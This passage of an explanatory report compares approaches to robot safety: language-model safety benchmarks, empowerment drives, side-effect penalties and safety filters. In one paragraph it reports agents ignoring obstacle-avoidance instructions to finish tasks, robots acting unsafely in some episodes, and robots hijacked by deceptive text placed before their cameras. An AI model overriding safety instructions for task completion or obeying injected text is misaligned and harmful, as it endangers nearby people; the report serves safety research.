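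The hardest test concerned the robot's own limits. For example, a model might be told that each of its arms could lift 10 kilograms, and then have to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely pick up. The models broke their instructions in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The top performers' most common errors involved the shape and type of the gripper.

Timing is also difficult. When Gemini 2.5 Pro watched videos of accidents about to happen, it misjudged the last moment for preventing the injury by an average of 0.75 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in that time, which could easily be the distance to the edge of the dock.

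Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model is better than its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, it halted a humanoid robot when somebody came close and resumed work only once the area was clear. It can also identify when an event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's motors, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure.

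The developer made these comparisons itself, and it does not treat the model as a substitute for conventional safety equipment. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company combines several layers of protection, which it compares to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

A robot that understands a rule won't necessarily follow it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were told to avoid obstacles but still displaced them in most episodes, because they treated finishing the task as their only objective. In another experiment, robots that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. Researchers have also hijacked robots that can read by placing deceptive text in view of their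 cameras. Neither a distance limit nor an empowerment score depends on written text, though false sensor readings could still cause either to fail.

### What remains of the argument from ambiguity

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* claimed in 2017 that robots can't act on "do no harm". That no longer holds for dangers that somebody describes in words, because a model that connects a pill in a child's mouth with poisoning has a usable idea of harm. The claim holds up better for a robot that has to relate "harm" to what its own cameras show and what its gripper can do, as the results on videos and lifting limits show.

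The new benchmarks hardly test Salge and Polani's other objection, that people disagree about harm, because Jindal and colleagues removed the scenarios on which their human raters disagreed too much. The 92.3 per cent therefore applies to cases where most people agree. The test would probably have excluded the question of whether a robot should take a cigarette away from an adult. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a single constitution for all robots, because rules have to fit local laws, cultures and workplaces. In their example, an instruction to pick up a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

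Empowerment can determine whether the robot should take the cigarette, but the answer depends on the time horizon the designers set. Over a few seconds, smoking takes away none of the smoker's options, so the robot leaves them alone. Over 40 years, it may take away a great many, so the robot has a reason to take the cigarette. Choosing a number for the horizon hides the disagreement about whether to intervene without settling it. With a written rule, the smoker can at least see what the designers decided and argue with it.

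### Penalties for side effects

Another family of methods preserves options by penalising a robot for unnecessary changes to its surroundings. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares the robot's present situation with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the robot had done nothing:

penalty = average of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s)), over all situations s

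where R measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the robot could get from one situation to another. Suppose the robot could save time by driving through a shelf of glass jars, and 20 out of 100 possible situations require the jars to be intact. Smashing them reduces R from 1 to 0 for those 20, so the penalty is 0.2. If the time saved is worth less than that, the robot goes round.

Alexander Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation (2020) uses a set of extra goals that the robot is not actually pursuing:

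penalty = average of |Q(goal, action) − Q(goal, doing nothing)|, over the extra goals

where Q is how well the robot could achieve the goal afterwards. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it penalises gains as well as losses. This discourages the robot from gathering power that it doesn't need.

Neither method requires the robot to help the worker at the dock. If the robot does nothing, the worker falls, but the worker also falls in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. Under relative reachability, a rescue usually brings no penalty or reward. Attainable utility preservation may even discourage it. Suppose one of four extra goals is to hand the worker a parcel, which the robot could do 90 per cent of the time if the worker is standing and never if the worker has fallen. If this is the last moment for a rescue, the rescue raises Q for that goal from 0 to 0.9, which results in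 a penalty of about 0.23.

Designers could instead use the starting situation as the baseline. The fall would then count against the robot, but so would every other irreversible change. The worker eating lunch is one such change, so the robot would have a reason to prevent it.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out that both methods measure what the robot can do, not what people can do. If the robot locks a worker in a storeroom and keeps the key, it can still reach every situation it could reach before, so its penalty may be close to zero. The paper describes its own measure of goal-attainment capability as a hybrid of the two methods, applied to people.

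### Combining a drive with constraints

Designers can combine a drive with a constraint. A safety filter could remove the forbidden actions, and the drive would then select from the rest. Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* describes this order for robots with a consequence engine, which rules out unsafe actions before the robot's usual controller picks from those that remain.

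Suppose the robot on the dock can stand still, roll into the gap to block it, or sound a horn. If it stands still, the worker falls and scores 0 bits. If it blocks the gap, the worker keeps 3.46 bits. The horn stops the worker in time eight times out of ten, leaving 3.70 bits when it works and 2.96 on average. Without a filter, the robot therefore blocks the gap. A one-metre distance rule forbids this, so the robot sounds the horn instead. In the worst case, this combination does better than the rule alone, which gives the robot no reason to act, or the drive alone, which might lead it to knock the worker over. But because of the filter, the robot fails to save the worker one time in five.

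Winfield and colleagues made the opposite choice and let their robot break its own rule against collisions to prevent something worse. This saves more people when the robot's predictions are right, but a wrong prediction makes it run into somebody for no reason, and the engineers can no longer promise to prevent such collisions. One compromise is to let the drive override the distance limit but never the force limit, so that the robot may touch the worker but not hit them hard.

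Human power could also serve as a constraint on how the robot pursues its task, like the limit on aggregate power described earlier. Suppose the robot must keep the worker's power at or above a fixed floor of 3 bits, enough to choose among eight places. If standing still would let the worker fall, standing still breaks this rule, so the robot must act in emergencies but is otherwise free to do its work. However, a worker in a cramped forklift cab might start with only 2.32 bits. The robot would then have to get them out, and if it couldn't, no action would satisfy the rule. A softer floor would forbid the robot only to leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. That avoids the problem with the cab but removes the duty to act. Either floor is only as reliable as the forward model behind it, whereas an inspector can check a one-metre limit with a tape measure.

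Of the experiments described so far, the crowd simulation by van der Heiden and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tested an empowerment robot against one with hand-written avoidance rules. But the empowerment robot also had penalties for collisions, and the robot was the only hazard to people in the simulation. A fairer test would run the same robot with a drive, with a set of limits, and with both. It would also include hazards that the robot did not cause, and count injuries from the robot separately from injuries it could have prevented.

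### How people perceive intrinsically motivated robots

People also have to be willing to have a protective robot around. Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 16 people spend about ten minutes with each of two versions of a toy robot, a rolling ball with a head. Both versions started with the same neural networks. One kept adapting them to increase predictive information, the drive that favours varied but predictable experience, and the other did not adapt. Fourteen people described the two behaviours differently, but none of the ratings differed significantly between the two versions.

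A larger study, *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2021), did find a difference. Its 24 participants rated the intrinsically motivated robot significantly higher on "warmth" than one that only reacted. In psychology, warmth covers qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness, and people tend to judge it before competence. The finding may not carry over to protective robots, because a rolling toy can't do much harm and predictive information gives a robot no reason to protect anybody. People may also stand too close to a robot if a drive makes it seem more trustworthy without making it safer.

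Human empowerment might affect people more directly, by changing how much control they have. Salge and Polani cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people controlling a system associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. That suggests people would like a robot that keeps out of their way. It doesn't show whether they would also accept one that blocks their path for their own safety, and people who have just avoided a fall may react differently from people who were never going to fall.
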